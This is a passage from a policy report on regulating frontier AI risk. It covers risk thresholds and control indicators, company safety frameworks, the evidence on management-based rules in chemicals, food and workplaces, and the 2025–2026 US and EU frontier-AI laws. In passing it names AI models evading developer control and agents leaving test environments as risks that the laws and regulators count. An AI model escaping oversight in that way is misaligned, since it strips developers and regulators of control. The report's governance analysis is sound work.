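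The developer then translates the risk tolerance into paired thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually by the model's score on a test of some dangerous ability. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must reach the paired one. If the developer can't achieve this, it must pause development until it can.

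An ordinary benchmark score gives little information about real harm, so Campos and colleagues propose basing the risk indicator on expert judgment. For example, a developer could ask security specialists, over several survey rounds, which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Tasks chosen this way would link the test score to real harm.

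Risk treatment means putting the safeguards in place and monitoring both indicators. Containment measures protect the model from theft and, if it can act on its own, limit where it can go. Deployment measures, such as filters and identity checks on customers, reduce misuse. Tests can show that a weak model is safe because it can't do the harm. Once a model can do it, the developer also needs what the framework calls assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that it won't. Campos and colleagues acknowledged in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a process that gave strong assurance of this for large language models, and asked developers to publish credible plans for creating one.

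### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer accepts at most a 1% chance per year that criminals will use its model to carry out a cyberattack costing more than $500 million. Its experts expect 20 capable groups to try each year. Let s be the chance that a group gets the model's full help despite the safeguards, and q the chance that a group with this help succeeds. If the groups' attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is

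1 − (1 − s × q)^20 ≈ 20 × s × q

To keep this within 1%, the developer needs s to be no more than 0.01 / (20 × q).

The risk indicator is the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and the experts estimate q for each score. The control indicator is the share of expert attackers that the safeguards stop in testing, which is an estimate of 1 − s.

| Score on hacking tasks | q | Annual risk without safeguards | Attackers the safeguards must stop |
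|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04% | 0.8% | None |
| 60% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 90% |
| 80% | 2% | 33% | 97.5% |

Suppose the new model scores 80% and its safeguards stop 94% of attackers, so s is 6%. The annual risk is then about 2.4%, more than twice the tolerance, and the developer has to hold the model back. It can either improve the safeguards until they stop 97.5% of attackers, or keep the current safeguards and release a less capable model, with q at most about 0.8%. Campos and colleagues expect developers will often have to limit capability, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks and capability is then the main thing a developer can vary.

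The calculation shows which assumptions matter. If the experts underestimated q by a factor of three, safeguards that stop 97.5% of attackers would leave an annual risk of about 3%. The independence assumption matters even more. If there is a 50% chance that someone publishes a way around the safeguards during the year, and all 20 groups would then use it, the annual risk rises to about 17%, even though the safeguards passed their test.

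The control indicator is also hard to measure. By the rule of three from the previous section, the developer would have to run about 120 independent attacks with no successes to show with 95% confidence that s is below 2.5%. Running that many attacks is feasible, but the testers would have to be as skilled and persistent as the criminals.

A law requiring a risk tolerance remains a management duty if the company chooses the 1%, but it becomes partly a performance rule if a regulator chooses the figure and punishes companies that exceed it. Such a rule is difficult to apply because the risk of rare disasters is hard to measure. Campos and colleagues accept that current methods can't rigorously show that a given control level keeps risk below the tolerance. For now, a regulator could enforce the paired thresholds, since it can check a test score, but it could not verify the 1% itself.

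### Who does what inside the company

Banks and many other large companies divide risk management into three lines. The first line is the operating teams, which at an AI developer are the people who train, test and sell the models. They create the risks and are responsible for controlling them. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set the methods and challenge the first line's conclusions. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs.

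In the worked example, an engineering team would run the hacking tests and build the safeguards. Risk staff would ask whether the testers had tried hard enough and where the estimate of 20 criminal groups came from. Months later, internal auditors would compare the release decision with the original test records to see whether anyone had left out an awkward result.

SaferAI's framework assigns similar roles but doesn't call them three lines. Each major risk has a risk owner, a named senior manager who decides what to do about it. A chief risk officer is accountable for the risk management process and advises these managers, but doesn't own any of the risks. Campos and colleagues insist on this separation because anyone with a release deadline, whether manager or adviser, has a reason to accept a weak argument for safety.

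The board of directors oversees senior management, usually through a risk or audit committee. Internal audit reports to that committee so that the managers under examination can't suppress its findings. But the board may learn little if staff at each level pass on only good news. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend anonymous reporting channels and protection for employees who raise concerns. They also recommend outside auditors, because internal ones may lack technical expertise.

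The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, uses a comparable scheme. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, lists four responsibilities that developers must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These correspond roughly to the board and the first, second and third lines, respectively. The code also requires developers to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The need for computing power is particular to AI, because a risk team can't repeat the engineers' tests without it.

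Companies have drawn these lines differently. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found that under Anthropic's 2025 framework, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether certain measures were sufficient. OpenAI had an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee with an oversight role. Under SaferAI's scheme, an officer who makes the final decision counts as a decision-maker, so someone else would have to challenge those decisions. A law that only requires a company to name a responsible officer would not settle whether that officer makes decisions or challenges them.

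### Company frameworks and international standards

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on general risk management (ISO 31000), AI (ISO/IEC 23894), product safety (ISO/IEC Guide 51) and medical devices (ISO 14971). Oxford University's AI governance initiative published the comparison in October 2025.

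The standards and the company frameworks differ most on how to find risks and decide which ones are acceptable. The standards require a broad search for sources of harm, including a record of what the organization doesn't know. The company frameworks mostly began with a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI included a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either sudden or irreversible. Those criteria keep the work manageable, but they would exclude a serious danger that nobody can yet measure.

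The standards' criteria for acceptable risk refer to the likelihood and severity of harm. The companies' thresholds usually described what a model could do, with no stated link to either, so it was unclear whether the same numbered level meant the same amount of risk for biological weapons as for automated AI research. The frameworks also relied heavily on model tests, but Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found little explanation of how several test results were combined into one judgment. Most frameworks were vague about resources for risk management or didn't mention them.

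In other respects the companies were ahead of the general standards. Some used quick tests for early signs of danger and ran expensive ones only if those signs appeared, a practice the standards rarely mention. They also had AI-specific safeguards such as gradual release and filters against misuse. Meta tied its risk thresholds to a decision to release a model, withhold it or stop developing it, whereas ISO 31000 allows a wide range of responses.

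The standards also define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, so the possibility of missing a sales target counts as a risk. The medical device standard defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A law that required developers to follow "recognized risk management standards" without naming one could protect developers' objectives ahead of the public.

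The comparison covers what companies published, and Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues repeatedly acknowledge that a company might do more internally. Campos helped write both the comparison and SaferAI's framework, so the comparison's criticism of the thresholds isn't independent support for the framework. But anyone can check whether the company documents mention likelihood, so this finding doesn't depend much on trusting the people who made it.

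### The case for explicit risk models

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should have to connect their tests to actual harm. They define risk modelling as combining scenarios that trace each step from a source of danger to the harm with estimates of each outcome's likelihood and severity. Most of them work at SaferAI, and the paper develops the part of SaferAI's framework that is hardest to carry out.

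The main argument is that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and can't replace it. Two models with the same hacking score can pose very different risks if one is open to everyone and the other only to a few hundred vetted security firms. The score also leaves out who the attackers are, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. Managers can't use scenarios without estimates to compare precautions, and a list of estimates without scenarios may simply reflect what was easy to measure.

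A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Touzet and colleagues say that a safety case doesn't aim to cover every route to harm or to estimate how likely each one is. They would use risk models as evidence for safety cases.

They also point to industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where they credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains. That is plausible, but those industries also had design rules, licences and accident investigations, so it is hard to know how much the modelling contributed. Their engineers also had an advantage over AI developers, because they designed machines such as reactors from parts whose functions they understood. A neural network's abilities come out of training, and its developers can explain only a little of how it works.

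Touzet and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties that result from this. There is little historical data on AI harm to use in estimating probabilities. A model's behaviour in a laboratory may not predict what it does elsewhere or how it interacts with other systems. Steps in a scenario can depend on each other, as in the worked example, where one published trick defeated the safeguards for all 20 groups at once. The worst harms are rare but very large, so a small error in their probability can change the whole estimate.

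Numbers produced under these conditions may give a false sense of precision. To address this, Touzet and colleagues recommend that experts make their estimates through a structured process that checks their calibration, state their uncertainty, and update the model as incidents and test results come in. These steps make the estimates reflect the experts' uncertainty more accurately, but they can't supply missing data. Risk models are therefore currently more useful for finding the assumptions that matter most than for proving that a system is safe. For example, a regulator would learn from the worked example to ask about published ways around the safeguards, even if it doubted the 1% figure.

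Touzet and colleagues don't want to rely on probabilities alone for the most severe outcomes. All five fields they reviewed (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Developers can't give such strong guarantees for current AI models because the models are so opaque, and Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems that developers can prove are safe.

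It leaves several decisions to governments, including who builds the risk models, who checks them, and how much risk is tolerable. It sketches an arrangement in which the law requires developers to build risk models, independent experts audit the models, and the regulator compares the results with a tolerance set in advance before certifying a model for deployment. If certification were compulsory, this would amount to licensing, with the developer's own risk analysis as the main evidence in its application.

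## Measured results of management rules in chemicals, food and workplaces

Management duties are based on the theory that companies will reduce a risk if the law makes them study it. Researchers have tested this theory in older fields, where harm is common enough to count. Many found a benefit, but it was often modest or short-lived, and some found no benefit.

### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

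In the early 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals, much as Massachusetts does. In *Are management-based regulations effective*, Bennear (2007) used data from about 31,000 manufacturing plants to test whether these laws reduced pollution. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a law covers with the change over the same period in a group that it doesn't. For example, if releases fell by 50 tonnes in states with planning laws and by 30 tonnes in similar states without them, the estimated effect of the laws would be a reduction of 20 tonnes.

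Certain kinds of toxic pollution fell 30% more in the states with planning laws, according to Cary Coglianese's summary of the study in *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global* (The Regulatory Review). Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the Harvard project behind the analysis, add that plants under these laws were more likely to change their operations to produce less waste. This suggests the planning worked at least partly as intended.

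The extra reductions tapered off about six years after a state adopted its law. A likely reason, based on Coglianese and Jennifer Nash's interviews with managers in Massachusetts, is that plants made the cheapest and easiest changes in the first few years. After that, quite a few of the managers found planning largely a paperwork exercise. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's model of the firm, since a plant that has made the profitable changes has few left to find.

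The release data are also incomplete, because plants must report a chemical only if they use more than a threshold amount. If a plant's use falls from just above the threshold to just below it, its reported releases drop to zero, although its real releases may hardly change. Stavins and Miller found that this could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. That 40% should not be subtracted from Bennear's estimate, which measures a difference between states rather than the total decline in one state. But a planning law gives plants an extra reason to drop below the threshold, which would make the law look more effective than it was.

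Another bias could make Bennear's 30% an underestimate. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 to study state pollution-prevention programmes, which offered technical advice, grants and awards. Some also charged fees or penalized plants that failed to report. The programmes reduced a plant's annual releases by 11–15% on average, and the knowledge spread through industries to plants in other states. If knowledge from planning laws spread in the same way, Bennear's comparison group benefited from those laws too.

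Bui and Kapon found that technical advice reduced releases only of chemicals that conventional rules did not already control. Fees and reporting penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

### Hazard planning for food

The food rules described earlier use a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A juice maker, for example, lists what could contaminate its juice at each stage, such as bacteria on fallen apples. It then finds the steps where it can prevent or remove each hazard. If one of those steps is heating, the company sets a minimum temperature and time, monitors every batch, decides in advance what to do with a batch that falls short, and keeps records that an inspector can read.

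Buzby and Crutchfield, of the US Department of Agriculture, trace the juice rule to a 1996 outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7, a dangerous strain of gut bacteria. The Food and Drug Administration proposed compulsory HACCP for juice in 1998 and issued the final rule in 2001. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, also used difference-in-differences to analyse federal data on foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 juice-related illnesses a year and concluded that its benefits compared favourably with its cost.

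This is probably the best evidence that a management duty made food safer, since it measures illness directly. Its main weakness is that official figures include only illnesses that are reported and traced to a food. Juice causes few outbreaks, so a single large one can change the result. Other factors may also have reduced illness. Regulators proposed warning labels for juice at the same time as HACCP, and the outbreak itself may have put people off untreated juice.

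Besides imposing a management duty, the rule required processors to reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe in their juice 100,000-fold, which is a performance rule. The study therefore supports the combination, but can't separate the effect of the planning from that of the fixed target.

The seafood rule had a worse result for at least one product. According to *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critique from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, illnesses from oysters in the United States nearly doubled by 2011 despite the rule. People eat many oysters raw, so processors have no heating step that would kill the bacteria. The figure has no comparison group, and the rise might have other causes, such as better reporting. But the missing heating step is a plausible explanation, because a company can plan carefully and still fail if nobody has a practical way to control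 the hazard.

### Compulsory safety programmes at work

Since 1991, California has required every employer to run an injury prevention programme. The employer must name the people responsible, look for hazards, correct them, investigate injuries and train staff. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011), a study for the research organization RAND, found no improvement in California's rate of workplace deaths relative to other states.

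They then looked at workplaces that the state had inspected, mostly in manufacturing, transport, wholesale trade and health care. If the programmes prevent injuries, workplaces that broke the rule should have had worse injury records beforehand, and those records should have improved after an inspector made them comply. The results depended on what the inspector had cited.

| What the inspector cited | Earlier safety record, compared with workplaces that complied | Injury rate after the citation |
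|---|---|---|
| Only the basic duty to have a written programme | Better | No effect found |
| A specific failing, such as a lack of training | Worse | About 26% lower |

A workplace's paperwork was a poor indicator of its safety. The largest improvement, a 44% fall in injuries, followed citations for poor training, but inspectors cited specific failings in only 5% of inspections. Senior officials told the researchers that inspectors often asked only whether an employer had a written programme. John Mendeloff, who led the study, described the safety effects as "real, but not very large" in an announcement carried by Medical Xpress (2012).

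The 26% figure comes from injury reports that employers file with the federal safety agency. Data from workers' compensation claims showed no effect, but those data had substantial gaps because employers faced no penalty for failing to report. The inspection as a whole may also explain part of the improvement, since an inspector who looks closely enough to find poor training may also find unguarded machines.

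The state also inspected only 8,000 to 10,000 of its more than 700,000 workplaces each year, an average of one inspection per workplace about every 70 to 90 years. Two decades after the rule began, inspectors making a first inspection were as likely to find no written programme as they had been in the rule's early years. Employers who had already received a citation were much less likely to break the rule again.

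*The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (Blatter, Rao and colleagues, 2014) found a larger effect. It compared injury rates among plumbers, painters, electricians and roofers in 41 states from 1982 to 2008. Where few workers belonged to a union, compulsory programmes reduced total injuries by 32% and injuries that led to lost working days by 38%. The effect shrank as union membership rose, probably because unions and employers already ran joint training that covered much of the same material.

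Blatter and colleagues controlled for wages, insurance costs and the workers' average age, among other things, but they had no direct measure of how strictly each state enforced its rule or how honestly firms reported injuries. They also left out deaths, though they acknowledge that Mendeloff and other researchers had found that construction injury rates tend to be higher where death rates are lower. In a safer workplace, some accidents that would have killed a worker may cause an injury instead, so a fall in injuries is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

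### Certified safety systems

Some companies voluntarily seek certification of their safety management systems. For many years the main international standard was OHSAS 18001, the basis for today's ISO 45001. Like the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 covers procedures and not results.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) matched certification records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's effect. The study therefore paired certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injury rates changed. By this comparison, certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. Pairing can't rule out every other explanation,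 since a new manager who cares about safety might both seek the certificate and make the workplace safer in other ways.

Results from Spain were less favourable. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
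| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and the rate was about 13 times as high in certified firms. This doesn't show that certification caused the deaths, because the survey compared firms at one point in time, deaths were few, and certified firms were more common in dangerous industries. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in such industries may seek a certificate because they are under more pressure to look safe.

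The two studies' findings about who gets certified can both be true. Dangerous industries may seek certificates more often, while the safer workplaces within each industry obtain them. The American study provides better evidence on cause because it follows workplaces over time. The Spanish study is mainly a warning against treating a certificate as proof of low risk. Results also differ among the smaller studies reviewed by Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues. A study of 149 Spanish firms found fewer accidents after certification, while studies of four companies in Colombia and six in Iran found no clear effect.

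### Why formal systems fail to change conduct

In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair describe Australian mines where elaborate safety systems had little effect on daily work. A head office could design a good system, but workers who mistrusted management saw it as a way to shift blame onto them, and some site managers followed the required steps without much commitment. Because the study is based on interviews, it can't measure how common this is or how many injuries it causes, but it does explain how a company can pass an audit of its documents while its staff work as before.

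Evidence from two other safety programmes fits this account. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program (2010)* found that injuries fell no faster at firms that chose to set up certified safety committees than at other firms. Firms that trained their committee members as required did have fewer injuries, but so many ignored this and other requirements that the programme had no detectable overall effect. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, found little sign that enrolling reduced injuries. However, firms that completed their action plans had up to 14% fewer injuries that led to lost working time, excluding COVID-19 cases.

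Firms that do the work may be keener on safety anyway, which could explain both results. In the pandemic study, firms may also have learned to manage claims differently, for instance by giving injured staff lighter duties so that no working time was lost.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to self-policing, which meant looking for their own violations and reporting them to the government. Facilities were more likely to honour this commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a history of poor compliance.

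They also found that facilities followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that volunteers only to escape punishment may do as little as it can. Inspectors don't choose their targets at random, so the study can't fully separate the effect of an inspection from the effect of whatever prompted it. Still, the results give little support to the idea that self-policing can replace government enforcement.

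### Conditions for success

Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, reported on a conference where researchers compared Bennear's results with those of three other programmes. The effects ranged from clearly positive to nonexistent. Members of one of the weaker programmes, a voluntary scheme for metal finishers, had made many of their improvements before it started. The effort to clean up Boston's Charles River succeeded, but much of the improvement seems to have come from inspections and enforcement after the government set a public goal.

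The studies suggest that a management duty works best when companies still have affordable improvements to find. This would explain why the gains in Bennear's data came early and later faded, and why the effect was weaker on construction sites with union training. Many participants at the conference thought the largest environmental gains required heavy investment or a change of business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would lead companies to make either. To achieve those gains, they wanted the government to require specific technologies or strict results.

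The company also needs a control that works and that someone can check. A juice maker can heat its juice and record the temperature, but an oyster seller has no equivalent step. The conference participants likewise wanted a clear goal, reliable measurements, and rewards or penalties large enough to matter.

Inspectors have to examine the work itself. Mendeloff and colleagues recommend that when inspectors find a hazard, such as an unguarded machine, they should ask the employer why its safety programme did not prevent it. British inspectors already do something similar with employers' risk assessments. Each visit would take longer, so inspectors would make fewer of them, but the employer would have to fix the programme as well as the machine. The approach also requires keeping some specific safety rules, because a breach of one gives the inspector a concrete reason to question the programme.

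### The limits of this evidence for AI

All of these studies counted harms that happen often enough to analyse. Chemical accidents are among the rarest of these harms, yet Coglianese and Nash describe work by Paul Kleindorfer that covered nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities. The AI harms that people fear most are far rarer, and some may have no precedent. Unlike bacterial contamination of apple juice, some would also involve attackers who search for gaps in a developer's precautions.

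Suppose that, without a law, a severe AI incident would happen once every ten years on average, and that ten years pass without one after a law takes effect. If incidents occur independently, the chance of this would be e^(−1), or about 37%, even if the law did nothing. That chance would fall to 5% after 30 years without an incident. A partial improvement would be much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction by comparing equal periods before and after the law, researchers would need about 150 incidents in the first period, which would take about 1,500 years at one per decade.

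Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group. Bennear could compare thousands of plants in states with and without planning laws, but there are only a few frontier developers. They sell in the same markets and can copy each other's precautions, so a law that covered only some of them would probably affect the rest. The models also change so much from year to year that comparing the same developer before and after a law would mix the law's effect with the effect of new technology.

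A regulator could instead count smaller failures, such as users getting past a safeguard or an agent leaving its test environment. These are worth tracking, but they may not rise and fall with the severe risk. Mendeloff found that injuries and deaths in construction tended to move in opposite directions, so a count of lesser harms can be misleading. A later section covers what aviation, nuclear power and other industries with rare disasters have learned from past accidents.

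The effect of management rules may fade less in AI than it did in factories. Factories ran out of easy improvements partly because their processes changed little, whereas a developer that releases a new model every few months will keep encountering new risks and perhaps new, easy ways to reduce them. Nobody has tested this, and frequent releases could equally turn planning into a routine that staff rush through.

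The findings on paper compliance apply more directly, because they concern how companies respond to inspectors and don't depend on how often disasters happen. An AI regulator could see within a year or two whether developers were taking a management duty seriously, for example by rerunning a sample of their safety tests or asking engineers what they had changed because of the risk plan.

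## Laws that make AI developers write and follow a safety framework

Frontier developers were writing safety frameworks before any law required them to. The laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly make that practice mandatory, so how much they require depends heavily on how much the companies choose to promise in their frameworks.

### From voluntary promises to legal duties

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish frameworks, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies set their own thresholds and faced no penalty for exceeding them. *Toward a Federal Framework*,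 a report by the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It counts 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments and places them among the two lightest of the nine.

California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. In the law's opening findings, legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The European Union took a different route, publishing a code of practice in July 2025 that describes how developers of the most capable models can meet the AI Act's existing requirement to manage severe risks.

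CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while bills close to existing industry practice became law. That closeness probably made the laws easier to pass and cheaper to obey, but it also means legislators started from what companies were already willing to do.

### What the companies promise

The frameworks all pair a short list of severe risks with capability thresholds and safeguards. They differ most in what the company must do when its safeguards fall short. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. In the February 2026 version, it no longer promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Instead, it committed to delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also added a commitment to publish regular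 risk reports.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI may relax these requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a review of the safety argument before the company launches a model at a critical capability level, and before large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Meta's 2025 framework was stricter on paper because it called for stopping development of a model at the highest risk threshold if the company couldn't reduce the risk.

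Because companies' frameworks differ, a law that requires each company to follow its own gives them different duties. One company may have to stop in a situation where another's framework allows it to continue because a rival has done so.

### Five regimes compared

Secondary sources disagree about when the state laws take effect. For New York, the confusion comes partly from an amending bill that became law on March 27, 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026). The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date. For Illinois, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the governor's signature to July 6, 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates it to July 7. Both give January 1, 2027 as the effective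 date, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the safety framework requirement starts a year later. So in December 2026, only California's law and the EU's rules are in force.

The fifth regime is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July 2026.

| | Who must have a framework | Risks that count | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Start of framework duty |
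|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
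| **Illinois SB 315** | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2028 |
| **EU AI Act and code of practice** | Developers of models trained with over 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Also large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights, among others | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
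| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Much as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |

The American definition of catastrophic risk also depends on how the harm comes about. California's version covers only harm in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The harm must also come from a single incident, which excludes large losses that build up over many incidents. If criminals used a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 companies in unrelated attacks, the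 $2 billion loss would not count, because no single attack would come near the threshold.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including its thresholds, its safeguards, outside assessment, protection against theft of the model, and risks from the developer's own use of the model. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

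The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law places some obligations on all frontier developers and others only on large ones. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, but don't need a safety framework.

The EU's code relies less on publication. A developer that signs it sends its full framework to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and publishes a summary only where that would help assess or reduce risk. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. But the AI Act itself requires developers of these models to assess and reduce severe risks, so a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

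### What one developer would owe

Suppose a developer has earned $2 billion and spent $4 billion on AI over the past three years, with $1.1 billion of the revenue coming in the last calendar year. It trains a model with 3×10^26 operations, three times the American threshold and 30 times the European one.

Under California law, the company is already a large frontier developer. It first needs to publish a framework, then produce the release report and summaries of internal risk, and give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously. A single violation could cost it up to $1 million, or about 0.09% of last year's revenue.

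**New York.** From January 2027, the company has similar duties to publish a framework and release reports, but only 72 hours to report an incident. It must also file a disclosure statement and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, help pay for the state's oversight through assessments on large developers. The final act omits the whistleblower protection found in earlier drafts.

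Illinois will require AI developers to protect whistleblowers and file a disclosure with the state from January 2027, and to have a safety framework and an outside audit from 2028. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of risks from internal use, and report critical incidents to both that agency and the attorney general.

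**European Union.** If the company offers the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission, assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. The maximum fine would be about $33 million, or 3% of last year's revenue.

Under the **FRONTIER Act**, the company would be a "large" developer but not a "very large" one, which requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. It would need an annual compliance audit and a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and it could not develop or operate the model without a current registration. It would not need the continuing outside assessment that the bill requires of very large developers. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost up to $30 million. One clause overrides state rules on frontier risk, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists all three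 state laws as targets, so they would largely stop applying.

The result depends on the company's revenue. If the same developer had spent $4 billion but sold almost nothing because it was saving its models for its own research, California would not require a framework. Neither would the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers with both high spending and at least some revenue. But a company that uses a powerful model only in-house could still lose control of it or have it stolen. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending would have covered this developer. The federal bill would let officials raise its thresholds as technology changes, but not lower them.

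### How much the company decides for itself

SB 53 is close to a pure management duty. The legislature chose the ten topics that a framework must cover, and the company decides the content, including which test result counts as dangerous, which safeguards to apply and when a change to a model is large enough to need a new report. Unlike the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which lets factories ignore their own plans, SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework. But no official has to approve the framework, and the law does not set a level of risk that it must achieve.

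The reporting duties are much more exact. The release report must list details such as the model's languages, release date and restrictions on use. Schuett and colleagues recommended this division, but they also wanted close supervision, which California's law doesn't provide.

The EU's code prescribes more of the content. It names four risks that every signatory must address: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and justify its rule for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. This remains management-based regulation because the developer still sets the tiers and the rule, but it has to state what it would refuse to do.

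The FRONTIER Act could fall anywhere between these two. Its list of framework topics resembles California's, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements and would review them every year. Companies would have as much freedom as in California if those requirements merely repeated the list, but a fixed threshold for, say, help with biological weapons would turn that part of the duty into a performance rule. New York's regulator can also make rules, so the RAISE Act may become stricter without a new statute.

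### Promising little, or promising less

Under SB 53, a developer could set its threshold for biological risk at the ability to design, make and release a pathogen without human help. Almost no model would reach that threshold, so the developer could comply fully with its framework while rarely having to do anything.

The law provides some protection against token frameworks. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks or how it manages them, so calling a token framework rigorous is legally risky. Employees who believe that the company is creating a serious danger can report it to the attorney general. Journalists, customers and rivals can read the framework and complain. But an honest, weak framework seems to be legal. Developers even have some incentive to write a weak one, because prosecutors can enforce a precise promise more easily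 than a vague one.

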